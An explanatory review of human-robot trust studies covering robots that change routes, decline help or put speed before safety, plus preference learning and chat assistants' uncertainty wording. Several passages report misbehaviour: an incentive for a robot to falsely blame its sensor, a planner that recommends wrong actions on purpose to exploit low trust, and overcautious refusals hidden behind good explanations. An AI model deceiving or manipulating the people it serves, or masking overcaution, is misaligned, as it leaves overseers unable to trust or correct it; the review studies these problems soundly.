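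In the model, however, participants with high trust sent the robot alone on all simple deliveries and 91% of complex ones. Judged by points alone, they trusted it too much, and any message that kept their trust high lowered their expected score. Denial kept trust high most often, so it may have lowered scores the most. Steering took extra effort that the score did not count, so some participants may have willingly given up points to avoid it.

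Mangalindan and colleagues advise against having a robot deny blame when it is at fault, but see no ethical problem with a truthful denial. If a robot fails to deliver medicine because nobody was there to receive it, the failure is weak evidence about the robot's reliability, and telling the person so improves the calibration of their trust.

Failing to restore trust can also be a mistake. Wadley reports that the *Three Strikes* researchers worry people will give up on robots before the robots can learn from their errors. The delivery experiment shows how this could happen. In the model, people with low trust who steered the robot themselves never regained high trust, because they did not see it succeed alone. Lee and See described the same problem for operators who leave a machine switched off. After fixing the fault, a designer could offer a trial on a delivery where failure would do little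 harm, so that people can see whether the robot has improved.

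## Robots that change the plan, refuse a request or put the mission first

A robot can also lose a person's trust when nothing is broken. It may leave the agreed route, turn down a request because somebody else needs help more urgently, or accept a risk to one teammate so that the team finishes on time. Designers have mostly responded by having the robot explain its actions.

Three experiments tested how much an explanation affects trust. In each, people played a computer game with a robot teammate and rated their trust at several points in the mission. The conflict is mildest in the first game, where the robot only changes the route to a shared goal. In the second, it helps someone else before the player, and in the third, it exposes the player to danger to save time. The games also differ in other ways, so comparisons between them are rough.

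### A robot that leaves the agreed route

People can dictate a robot's every move, name a standard procedure for it to follow, or state only the goal. A robot given only a goal will sometimes surprise them. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied such a surprise with 82 people, most of them university students.

Each participant walked through a virtual landscape with a four-legged robot. The team had to reach a drop zone before a helicopter arrived with supplies, and the participant also had to count barrels that might contain explosives. Participants saw the planned route on a map and in a video, and learned they had to follow it strictly because the team had coordinated it with the pilot. They then walked the route in a training mission, crossing a river by a bridge.

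In the real mission, the robot turned off the route before the river came into view. It turned silently for half of the participants, and for the other half it announced the turn and said it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up.

Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale, and the researchers combined the ratings into one trust score. Just after the turn, the robot that explained itself scored 1.2 points higher than the silent one. Trust had dropped for the silent robot but stayed stable for the one that explained itself.

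Some participants then read that the team had crossed the dry riverbed and arrived two minutes early. Others read that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the team had missed the helicopter. Afterwards, trust was 1.6 points higher among participants whose mission had succeeded, and the advantage of explaining had shrunk to 0.8 points.

The outcome changed trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself, although Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to soften the effect of failure. If the effects of explanation and outcome simply add together, trust ended about 0.8 points higher for a robot that kept silent and succeeded than for one that explained itself and failed, but that difference was not statistically significant.

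Judging the robot by the outcome is partly reasonable, because a failed detour is evidence about its judgement. In the failed missions, the robot's reason was also wrong, since the riverbed had not fully dried up. Participants couldn't have known this when the robot turned, so the explanation protected trust just as well when it was false. Such explanations make trust more accurate only if the robot's reasons are usually right or people can check them.

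The experiment also has a confound, because only the explaining robot spoke. Kox and colleagues reply that it also gave spoken updates during the training mission, where they had no effect on trust. This makes it unlikely that people just prefer a robot that talks. But any remark at the moment of the turn might have reassured people, because it would have shown that the robot was turning deliberately. A third group that heard only "right turn" would have separated the effect of the announcement from the effect of the explanation.

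Participants who heard the updates reported no greater workload and counted the barrels just as accurately. The explanation had no clear effect on perceived benevolence, which makes sense because the robot and the participant still shared the goal of reaching the drop zone in time.

### A robot that declines to help at once

Teammates in different parts of a building know different things, so a justified refusal can look like disloyalty. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) created this situation in a firefighting game that lasted about 20 minutes. The 38 players, aged 19 to 51, searched a building with a robot that moved on its own and came when they called. They could put out half of the fires alone but needed the robot's help with the rest.

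Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called it. It was helping someone else to leave the building, which the player could not see, and it returned to help the player after 30 seconds. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot could not come right now because it had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust nine times, on a scale from 1 to 10:

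| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Refusal with a reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Knowing the reason for the refusal did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, which was 3.21 points for players who knew it and 3.85 points for those who did not. Players who knew the reason later regained almost all of the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. The difference between the groups at the end of the game was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

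Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to being turned down and only later consider the reason. The robot's later behaviour may also have mattered, since it helped with the remaining shared fires in both versions of the game. Players who knew about the evacuation could treat the refusal as an exception, while players told only that the robot was "busy" might expect it to be busy again at the next fire. If so, the reason worked because it helped players interpret what the robot did later, and it might have done little for a robot that kept refusing.

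The results of the 20-item trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, were less favourable. The average score, out of 100, fell by 6.35 points among players who read "I'm busy" and by 5.79 points among those who received a reason. Only the first decline was statistically significant (p = 0.047, against 0.090 for the second), which Webb and colleagues take as further evidence that the explanation helped.

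However, the declines differ by about half a point, and having one p-value just below the threshold and another just above it does not show that the groups differed. The researchers also compared scores before and after the game with a Mann-Whitney U test, which is meant for two separate groups. The same players answered both times, so a paired test would have been appropriate and might have made either decline look more or less certain.

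Some individual answers fit the researchers' interpretation. Players who received the reason rated the robot higher after the game for having integrity and for acting as part of the team, while ratings from the other players fell. An unexplained refusal would be expected to damage these beliefs. But each group had only 19 people and no tests were reported for the individual items, so this evidence is only suggestive.

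The reason was only one difference between the two messages. "I'm busy" is curt, and the longer message also implied that the robot would come afterwards. A polite refusal that promised help in 30 seconds without giving a reason might have worked as well.

Other research suggests that it helps if a robot offers an alternative when it refuses an order. In *When Robots Say No*, a separate paper with the same main title, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked people to rate a robot's responses to unsafe orders. In one scenario, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot obeys, refuses while expressing concern about the danger, or refuses and offers to bring a dolly instead. Participants gave the highest trust ratings to refusals that offered an alternative and the highest empathy ratings to those that expressed concern.

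Kuzmenko and Shvai then used the ratings to build a simulated human partner for training robot software. They report that explained refusals help sustain the simulated partner's trust. This adds little evidence beyond the ratings, because the formula for that trust already contains a term for explanations. The simulation is more useful for showing that safety training made the software more robust but also more likely to be overcautious. A good explanation for an unnecessary refusal would hide this overcaution from the person.

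### A robot that puts speed before safety

In the firefighting game, the player lost half a minute of help. The conflict was more serious in *Trust violations due to error or choice*, where the robot's decision put the participant in danger. Esther Kox, who also led the study of the changed route, and her colleagues had 44 students each carry out two virtual military missions, searching an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible.

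The students followed a partner that could detect explosives, which was a four-legged robot for half of them and a human soldier for the other half. The partner's first instruction steered them safely around an explosive. Shortly after its second instruction, there was an explosion a few metres ahead, but no one was injured.

The partner then explained what had happened. In one mission, it admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had advised the quickest route because the team was losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the partner had exposed the student to danger. Students rated the partner on a five-point scale:

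| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner explained an error, all three ratings rose, and benevolence returned to its original level. When it explained a choice, ability rose and integrity stayed about the same, but benevolence fell by a further 0.5 points.

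Perceived ability was still at least a full point below its original level after either explanation, so the researchers are generous in describing both as repairing it. Every student heard an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the ratings would have recovered without one. Students had also walked further without another explosion before the last rating, and that alone may have restored some confidence.

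The difference in benevolence is more convincing. The same students experienced an explosion in both missions, but rated the partner's benevolence 3.8 after hearing about an error and 2.7 after hearing about a choice. Other experiments also find that people distinguish failures of competence from failures of character. In *Would You Trust Me Now*, integrity violations damaged moral trust more, while competence failures damaged trust in performance more. Many such experiments use a robot that acts selfishly or breaks a promise. Kox's team wanted a more realistic conflict, in which the robot has a defensible reason for a decision that harms the person.

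The students' ratings did not differ between the robot and the human soldier, although the researchers had expected people to judge a robot more harshly for an error and a human more harshly for a risky choice. But both partners were animated figures with few ways of interacting, and only 22 students worked with each. Students might have responded differently to a real soldier, who could also have been hurt in the explosion.

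Students trusted the partner less in their second mission, whichever explanation it gave. Those who heard about the choice first gave average trust ratings of 3.4 in that mission and 3.3 in the error mission. Those who heard about the error first gave 3.6 and then 3.2. About half of the students had each order, so this effect can't account for the difference between the explanations. Distrust of the first partner may have carried over to the second, although the researchers had emphasised that the partner had changed.

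### Did the honest explanation fail?

The honest explanation of the partner's choice largely failed to restore trust. Students rated the partner as less benevolent after the explanation than immediately after the explosion. But they also learned from the explanation that the partner would put speed ahead of their safety, so they should expect less protection from its next instruction. If the goal is calibrated trust, a lower benevolence rating is the right response, and the researchers acknowledge that both explanations may have improved calibration.

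The ratings support this interpretation. Students liked this partner less than the one that had made an error, but they did not consider it less intelligent, and their rating of its ability rose. Only their trust in its benevolence, which the explanation had called into question, fell further. If students had simply been angry, they would probably have marked the partner down on everything.

By the same standard, the explanation of the error may have worked too well. The ability rating rose from 2.4 to 3.0 after the partner said that its sensor was too weak to detect an explosive, even though nobody had replaced the sensor and the next instruction depended on it. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The weak sensor would endanger someone following the robot through a minefield whichever one they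 blamed. The admission of fault may also have worked as an apology.

However, the experiment can't show which ratings were too high or too low, because the researchers scripted the missions and the partner had no actual error rate to compare with the ratings. Students may have overreacted to the explosion, in which case some recovery in the ability rating was appropriate.

It is also unclear why an honest admission did not improve the integrity rating, but its timing may be one reason. Students learned only halfway through the mission that their safety was not the partner's top priority, and the researchers suggest that the students may have seen the earlier silence as dishonest. If so, a designer should have the robot disclose its priorities sooner.

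The right level of trust also depends on who is relying on the robot. Kox's team point out that soldiers may have learned to put the mission before their own safety. A soldier who shares the robot's priorities has less reason to feel betrayed when it puts the mission first, and could reasonably keep trusting it.

A stronger test would measure whether people still rely on their partner afterwards. This experiment could not, because the students had to stay close to their partner whatever they thought of it. *Red or Blue Door* (2024) describes an attempt to measure reliance with 75 participants in a virtual-reality maze, who could follow or ignore a drone's advice in each room. The researchers planned to compare the effects of errors and choices, but too few people followed the advice to do so. It is therefore still unknown whether people rely less on a robot after learning that it chose to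 put them at risk.

### The incentive to blame something else

A dishonest explanation might earn a robot partner a higher benevolence rating. A partner that admitted choosing the risky route scored 2.7. If it had falsely blamed a weak sensor, it would presumably have scored about 3.8, because students could not check what had caused the explosion. A designer who judged explanations only by how much trust they restored would therefore choose the false explanation.

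An experiment by Bai and Chen, which Webb and colleagues describe, had similar results. A robot departed from a person's instructions during a navigation task, then attributed the failure to its integrity, its ability or external circumstances, or gave no explanation. Blaming external circumstances repaired trust most, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least.

Bai and Chen based their explanations on attribution theory, which concerns how people decide what caused an event. A person who believes that the robot turned because a corridor was blocked has little reason to expect it to turn in an open one. This explanation improves calibration if the corridor really was blocked. But if the robot turned because it ranked another task higher, the person will be unprepared the next time the two tasks conflict.

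Blaming an external cause may not always be the best way for a machine to repair trust. *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, an online experiment with 743 observations, compared apologies that accepted blame, apologies that blamed an external cause, denials and no repair. Attribution theory explained only part of the results. People also did not distinguish between failures of competence and failures of integrity in quite the same way for machines as they would for humans.

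A false explanation can also do harm even if nobody discovers it. Suppose a robot takes a dangerous shortcut to save time and blames its sensor. The team replaces the sensor and sends the robot out again, and the robot takes another dangerous shortcut for the same reason. The people who could change its priorities never learn that they need to. If the team does discover the lie, it has grounds to doubt the robot's integrity as well as its benevolence. Sebo and colleagues observed people retaliating against a robot that denied a breach of integrity, which suggests that people may act on such doubts.

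One safeguard would be to generate the explanation from the robot's record of its decision and keep that record for inspection. Someone could then check after the mission whether the robot had detected the explosive and how it had weighed time against risk. This would make it riskier for a company to program the robot to give a convenient excuse, but it would not help the person who has to decide immediately whether to keep following the robot.

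### Agreeing on priorities before the mission

If disclosing a priority late damages trust, disclosing it early might do less harm. Kox's team expect that students who knew the partner's priorities beforehand would have responded differently to the explosion, partly because civilians in the team's earlier drone experiment lost less trust after a mistake if the drone had stated its uncertainty. But a priority is a different kind of information from a probability. Warning people that advice may be wrong encourages caution, but someone who learns that the robot puts speed first may reject it altogether. *Red or Blue Door* was also meant to test the effect of knowing the drone's intentions in advance, but low compliance prevented that analysis too.

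Whatever its effect on trust, early disclosure also lets a person who objects to the robot's priorities ask for a slower route or a different partner before the mission. Someone who learns of those priorities only after an explosion can use the information only to understand what went wrong. Kox and colleagues similarly support having the robot ask permission before it changes the planned route, or having the team agree in advance when it may do so without asking.

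Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, develop this into a plan for the whole mission. Before setting out, the team would decide which tasks the robot may do alone, which it should do under supervision and which a person should control remotely. The plan would also specify what triggers a switch between these arrangements. If the robot faced a moral dilemma, such as whether to continue watching a building or help a civilian escape, it would ideally refer the decision to a human teammate. Webb and Hunt doubt that designers can program a robot in advance to handle such conflicts of values, and they would keep people responsible for them.

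They also question whether a team should try to restore trust fully. They aim for "satisficing" trust, or enough trust for the task at hand. The team can raise trust in the robot to reach this level, but should lower it when the robot suits the task poorly. The team can also change the task so that it requires less trust. For example, a scout who knows that a robot favours speed could use it to detect explosives but choose the route personally. The scout might still doubt the robot's benevolence but would depend on it less.

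This addresses a real conflict of goals more usefully than a better-worded explanation would, because it changes what the robot can do to the person. But the full framework is a proposal, and the firefighting game shows how hard it could be to apply. A robot that is helping someone out of a burning building may have no time to ask for a decision. The teammate it would ask may also be the one demanding its help, and that teammate can't see the evacuee. A rule that evacuees come first would avoid the delay, but a team can only write rules for dilemmas it foresees.

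### Showing the robot's goal while the person can still correct it

A robot sometimes pursues the wrong goal because it has misidentified what the person wants. This can happen with assistive robot arms that people steer with a joystick. In shared autonomy, the software predicts which object the user wants and helps move the arm towards it. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing users this prediction helps.

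The arm combines the two sets of commands as a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

The arm's movement is u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r, where u_h is the user's command and u_r is the software's. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and rises as the software becomes more confident of its guess about which object the user wants. Suppose the user pushes left towards a bottle at full speed (−1), while the software steers right towards a can (+1) with a weight of 0.7. Then u = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, so the arm moves right, against the user's command. Without a display, the user may not know whether the software has chosen the wrong object or is only taking an odd path to the correct one.

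In the experiment, 25 people used such an arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. The software stayed the same, but the information it gave varied. One display drew a box around the object the software predicted the user wanted. A fuller display drew boxes around all the candidates and gave a confidence score for each. One spoken version named the most likely object, and another named every object with a confidence score above 40%. Participants also used the arm without any of this information.

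In both tasks, all four forms of feedback made the software's guess match the user's actual goal more of the time and change less often during a trial. Belsare and colleagues treat those changes as a sign of how often users had to correct the arm. Adding the other candidate goals did not significantly improve on showing or naming only the most likely one.

Trust improved less consistently. It rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task, where it averaged 5.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.56 without feedback. In the simpler shelving task, no form of feedback raised trust significantly. Knowing the arm's goal therefore helped people control the arm even when they did not report trusting it more.

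People's preferences depended on the task. For shelving, 52% preferred the display with all the candidates and 24% preferred the single box. For sorting, 16% preferred the full display and 48% preferred the single box. One participant liked seeing the confidence scores during shelving but did not look at them while sorting. The longer spoken version was unpopular in both tasks, and one person found it too distracting. Participants knew which version they were using, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings. The improvement in the software's guesses does not depend on those ratings.

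The advantage of this kind of transparency over the explanations in the three games is that the user can act on it immediately. Someone who sees a box around the wrong object can steer more firmly towards the right one, and the software will update its prediction. The firefighters and scouts could only read or listen to the robot's reason.

But the arm's only goal was to help the user, so a correct guess ended the conflict. A display on the scouting robot could have shown that it was taking the quickest route despite the danger. The scout would also have needed the authority to overrule the robot and choose a safer route.

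## A robot that learns its partner's priorities

A robot can also reduce goal conflict by adopting its partner's priorities, which leaves it with less to explain. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this in a simulated search mission. Each participant played a soldier searching 40 buildings for gunmen. At each building, a drone reported the probability of a threat, and a robot adviser recommended whether to call an armoured vehicle for protection.

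Calling the vehicle takes about 15 seconds. A soldier who goes in without it loses 5 points of health if there is a gunman inside. The soldier should finish quickly and stay healthy, but the instructions let the participant decide how to balance the two. Unlike the scout whose partner chose a dangerous route to save time, the participant makes the final decision.

### How different weights produce a disagreement

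The model describes what the human and the robot each want as a reward, which is a weighted sum of two losses:

R = −w_h × (health lost) − w_c × (time lost)

The weights w_h and w_c add up to 1, and the human's can differ from the robot's.

Suppose using protection takes 3 units of time, and meeting a threat without it reduces health by 10 units. The human weights health at 0.7 and time at 0.3. The human's weighted loss is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 with protection and, on average, 0.7 × 10 × p = 7p without it, where p is the probability of a threat. The human therefore wants protection when p exceeds about 0.13. The robot weights health at 0.4 and time at 0.6, so it compares 1.8 with 4p and recommends protection only when p exceeds 0.45.

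The human and the robot disagree only between those values. At a threat probability of 0.3, for example, the human prefers protection (0.9 against 2.1) and the robot recommends going in without it (1.2 against 1.8). Moving the robot's health weight halfway to the human's, to 0.55, would remove most of the conflict. The robot would then recommend protection above a threat probability of about 0.25, and the disputed range would shrink from 32 percentage points to 12.

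### Planning around the person's trust

A recommendation has an effect only if the person follows it, and bad advice now makes the person less likely to follow good advice later. Bhat and Shi therefore plan the robot's recommendations with a trust-aware Markov decision process, a model for choosing a sequence of actions. The state in this model is the person's trust, a number t between 0 and 1, which the robot's actions change.

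The rule for updating trust after i recommendations is:

t_i ~ Beta(α_i, β_i)

α_i = α_0 + v^s × (number of successes)

β_i = β_0 + v^f × (number of failures)

The Beta distribution spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1, with an average of α / (α + β). A recommendation counts as a success if it turns out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the human's weights. The starting values α_0 and β_0 represent initial trust, and v^s and v^f set how strongly a success or failure affects that person's trust. If α is 6, β is 4, v^s is 1 and v^f is 2, average trust starts at 0.60. A success would raise it to 7/11, or 0.64, while a failure would instead lower it to 6/12, or 0.50.

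The model also predicts that people follow advice with probability t and otherwise decide for themselves, usually picking the action with the better expected reward. They therefore choose the recommended action with probability t + (1 − t)q, where q is the probability that they would choose it when deciding for themselves.

A robot that plans around trust could also exploit it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated people who do the opposite of what they are told when their trust is low. The robot's best plan was then sometimes to recommend the wrong action on purpose. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, write that their own model of behaviour avoids this problem as long as the human and the robot have the same values, but this assurance does not cover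 cases where their values differ.

### Inferring the weights from choices

The robot learns the human's weights by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers priorities from choices. It starts with a probability for each possible health weight. After each choice, it multiplies each probability by how likely the choice would have been under that weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Its new estimate is the average health weight under these updated probabilities.

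Suppose the robot in this example thinks the human's health weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, so its estimate is 0.55. At a threat probability of 0.2, it recommends going in unprotected, but the human calls the vehicle. If the model's setting for how consistently people choose the better option is 1, a person who chose without regard to the advice would call the vehicle 62% of the time with a weight of 0.7 and 27% of the time with a weight of 0.4. The robot therefore raises the probability of the higher weight to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.27), or 70%, and its estimate to 0.61. At the next building with the same threat level, it would recommend protection.

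The robot learns much less when the human accepts its advice. With trust at 0.6, acceptance would have raised the probability of the lower weight only from 50% to 54%, because a trusting person might have followed the advice anyway. With trust at 0.9, the probability would have risen only to 51%. Overtrust therefore also makes it harder for the robot to learn what the person wants.

The method can also mistake doubt about the drone for a preference. A participant who thinks the drone misses gunmen may call the vehicle even at low threat levels, and the robot would infer that the participant cares more about health.

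### Three robots compared

Bhat and Shi compared three strategies:

- The non-learner assumes that the human has the same weights as the robot.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the human's weights and uses them to predict trust and behaviour, but still pursues its own.
- The adaptive learner estimates the human's weights and adopts them.

Including the non-adaptive learner helps separate the effect of knowing what a person wants from the effect of acting on it. The participants, all University of Michigan students, each completed one mission with each strategy and rated their trust after every building.

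In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robot started from an estimate of human priorities. The researchers made this estimate by running the learning method on data from an earlier study of similar students, who mostly put health first. In the second, with 24 other students, the robot started with every weight equally likely.

| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
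|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed start (30 students)** | | | |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload (0–100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed start (24 students)** | | | |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
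| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adapting had no evident benefit when the robot had an informed start. When it didn't, the adaptive learner earned significantly more trust than either of the others, and students followed seven more of its recommendations. Learning the weights without adopting them hardly helped.

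The size of the second result depends on a weak comparison. Bhat and colleagues explain in their early report, which covers 12 participants, that the uninformed estimate also set the weights of the robots that did not adapt. Those robots weighted health and time equally, while most people in this task care more about health. The experiment therefore shows that adapting is better than keeping arbitrary priorities. Trust in a robot with fixed but well-chosen priorities was at least as high in the first experiment (0.73) as trust in the adaptive learner was in the second (0.65), although the two experiments had different students.

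Adapting also did not clearly improve mission results. The performance score combined the health and time left at the end, using weights that participants had stated beforehand, and the differences between strategies were not significant in either experiment. A University of Michigan news release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), nevertheless announced that team performance had improved. In the second experiment, students *felt* they had performed better with the adaptive learner. With 24 people and widely scattered scores, a real improvement of a few points could have gone undetected.

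The researchers suggest that students usually had enough information to decide and made similar choices whatever the robot recommended. If so, they followed the adaptive learner more because it had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. Such advice saves effort, and students did report less workload and frustration. Their higher trust in its benevolence would be deserved, since it was pursuing their priorities. But the experiment provides no evidence that relying on it improved their decisions.

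### When a good first estimate is enough

The informed estimate worked well partly because the students resembled one another and the people in the earlier study. Designers will often have a more varied group of users. In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Jessica Lee (2024) asked 132 people to choose 13 of 20 patients for a clinic to treat. She told them to maximise a total score while keeping the points for patient relationships at least 10 above those for profit. Even so, 42 participants (32%) set their own goals, and 38 of them put the severity of the patients' conditions first.

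After choosing a plan, participants could replace it with one from a human or automated collaborator. Of the 66 people whose collaborator followed the official goals, 39 accepted the collaborator's plan. None of the other 66 accepted a plan that ignored the relationship rule. Breaking that rule also carried a heavy penalty, so they may have rejected the plan because it scored badly rather than because the collaborator's goals were misaligned. The self-imposed goals are better evidence for adaptation, because no fixed set of priorities would have suited everyone.

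Adapting may also make people less willing to rely on a robot when it has little left to learn. In Bhat and Shi's first experiment, students intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). The researchers suggest that even small adjustments made the adaptive learner less predictable. The difference in intended reliance was the only significant one among seven measures, so it could be a chance result.

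A driving study gives some support to the idea. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove in a simulator while an automated car repeatedly tried to merge into their lane. One version yielded predictably, and another switched between yielding and asserting itself depending on how the driver had been behaving. On seven-point scales, drivers gave the switching car a median of 4 for predictability and 3 for trust, compared with 6 and 5 for the yielding car. But the switching car adapted to compete with drivers for the lane, whereas Bhat and Shi's robot adapted to serve the person, and the competition could have lowered trust by itself.

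Drivers learned to take advantage of the yielding car and let it merge less and less often. A robot that always gives way to the person it is dealing with may fail the passenger or employer it is supposed to serve.

### Misalignment that shows only when the risk is high

A robot whose priorities differ from its partner's may lose more trust when the task is more dangerous. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the search mission with different weights and threat levels. Misalignment reduced trust when 70% of the buildings contained a threat, but had little effect when 30% did.

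Much of this follows from the rule for updating trust. In the simulation, meeting a threat without protection reduced health by 10 units, and using protection took 10 units of time. A robot that weights health and time equally has no reason to recommend protection, even when a threat is certain. A human with a health weight of 0.7 would want protection when the probability of a threat is above about 0.43. But people in the model judge advice by how it turned out, and going in unprotected turns out well whenever the building contains no threat. Always advising people to go in unprotected therefore succeeds in 70% of buildings at the low threat level and 30% at the high one.

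When risk is low, people could therefore be trusting the misaligned robot too much. The robot would send the soldier unprotected into a building where the drone had almost certainly found a gunman, but such buildings are too rare for trust to fall much. The person may learn about the robot's priorities only when the mission becomes dangerous.

Judging by outcomes can also penalise a robot that shares the person's priorities. In the earlier example, the human wants protection at a threat probability of 0.3, but it will prove unnecessary in seven buildings out of ten. The update rule counts the robot's recommendation to use protection as a failure each time. In the simulation, trust was generally low when both the human and the robot were extremely cautious. Bhat and colleagues conclude that complete alignment may not always be best, and suggest looking for a middle ground. That might raise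 trust, but it would mean giving cautious people riskier advice than they want. When protection proves unnecessary, reminding them of the odds might address the cause more directly.

These results come from simulated people whose behavior follows the researchers' equations. The same chapter presents the results from the 24 students as confirmation, but the students' mission had threats in 23 of the 40 buildings, which the researchers treat as high risk. No real participants did the low-risk version, so the claim that misalignment matters less when risk is low remains a prediction.

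### Whose priorities should the robot adopt?

A robot cannot fully adapt to two partners whose priorities conflict. Suppose two soldiers must enter together, and one has a health weight of 0.7 and the other 0.4. The cautious soldier would want protection when the probability of a threat is above 0.13, and the bold one only when it is above 0.45. A robot that averages their weights will recommend protection above about 0.25. Its advice will therefore go against the cautious soldier's priorities between 0.13 and 0.25, and against the bold soldier's between 0.25 and 0.45.

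A person's priorities may also be bad for them. The University of Michigan gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's pain against long-term recovery. A patient who consistently chooses less pain may have accepted a slower recovery, or may just be tired and regret the choice in six months. The robot observes the same choices in both cases. If it adapts to them, the patient may trust it more because it makes therapy too easy.

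Priorities can also change. Bhat and Shi's method treats the weights as fixed throughout a mission, although someone running out of time might reasonably accept more risk. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people to choose repeatedly which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants changed their answer to the same question between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the trade-off was hard. Hard choices also reveal the most about a person's weights, because nearly everyone answers the easy ones alike. A robot can treat some inconsistency as noise, but it can't tell from the choices alone whether a person was distracted or had changed their mind.

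People could correct such mistakes more easily if they could see what the robot had learned. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) studied a learner with several teachers, such as a household robot that different family members teach to set the table. A teacher who missed the others' lessons may waste time repeating them. The learner therefore shows the teacher two examples in order of preference, which it chooses to correct the teacher's likely misconceptions about what it has learned.

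In an experiment with 101 people who took turns with a simulated teacher, the learner ended closer to the correct preferences with these corrections than with no statement or a general summary of its beliefs. During participants' own turns, the learner made more progress with the corrections than with no statement, but not more than with the summary. Participants and the simulated teacher taught the same preferences, so the experiment did not test what happens when family members want different things. Seeing what the robot had learned could at least show them that they disagree.

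People can also set their preferences directly. *FEAST* (2025) describes a feeding robot that users personalise themselves. Two care recipients each tried it at home for three meals, and both adapted it to their needs. Two users are too few to show how well this would work for others, but people who choose a setting know what they have told the robot to do and can change it before the next meal.

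## Chat assistants that express doubt

A chat assistant's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Someone who asks it a question therefore needs another sign of how likely the answer is to be right, and designers can provide one in four ways:

- Hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…"
- A stated percentage, such as "I am 60% confident that…"
- Declining to answer
- A marker that the interface adds to the text, such as a highlight on doubtful words

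Microsoft gives both quoted phrases as examples in its design guidance. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

### Why the wording can mislead

The language model behind a chat assistant writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers can turn these probabilities into a measure of the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a short answer, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability it assigns to "true".

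Users normally see only the text, which can sound surer than the model's probabilities warrant. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) suggests two reasons for this but does not test either. First, developers adjust models towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may favour persuasive ones. Second, once the model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

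A percentage in the assistant's answer is also generated text, so it can be wrong in the same way. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that these percentages are less accurate than the model's internal probabilities, although suitable prompts can make the percentages well calibrated for short factual questions.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) uses the word miscalibration for a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. For a chat user, the important mismatch is between the wording and the answer's actual chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues measure how far it misleads people in two ways. The first measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

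ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a user is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 45% are right. Weighting each difference between confidence and accuracy by its share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points. The calibration gap is the difference between the error calculated from people's confidence and the error calculated from the model's internal confidence.

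The second measure is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, an assistant that added "I'm 70% sure" to every answer, and was right 70% of the time, would have no calibration error, but its users couldn't use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

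### Hedges in a medical search engine

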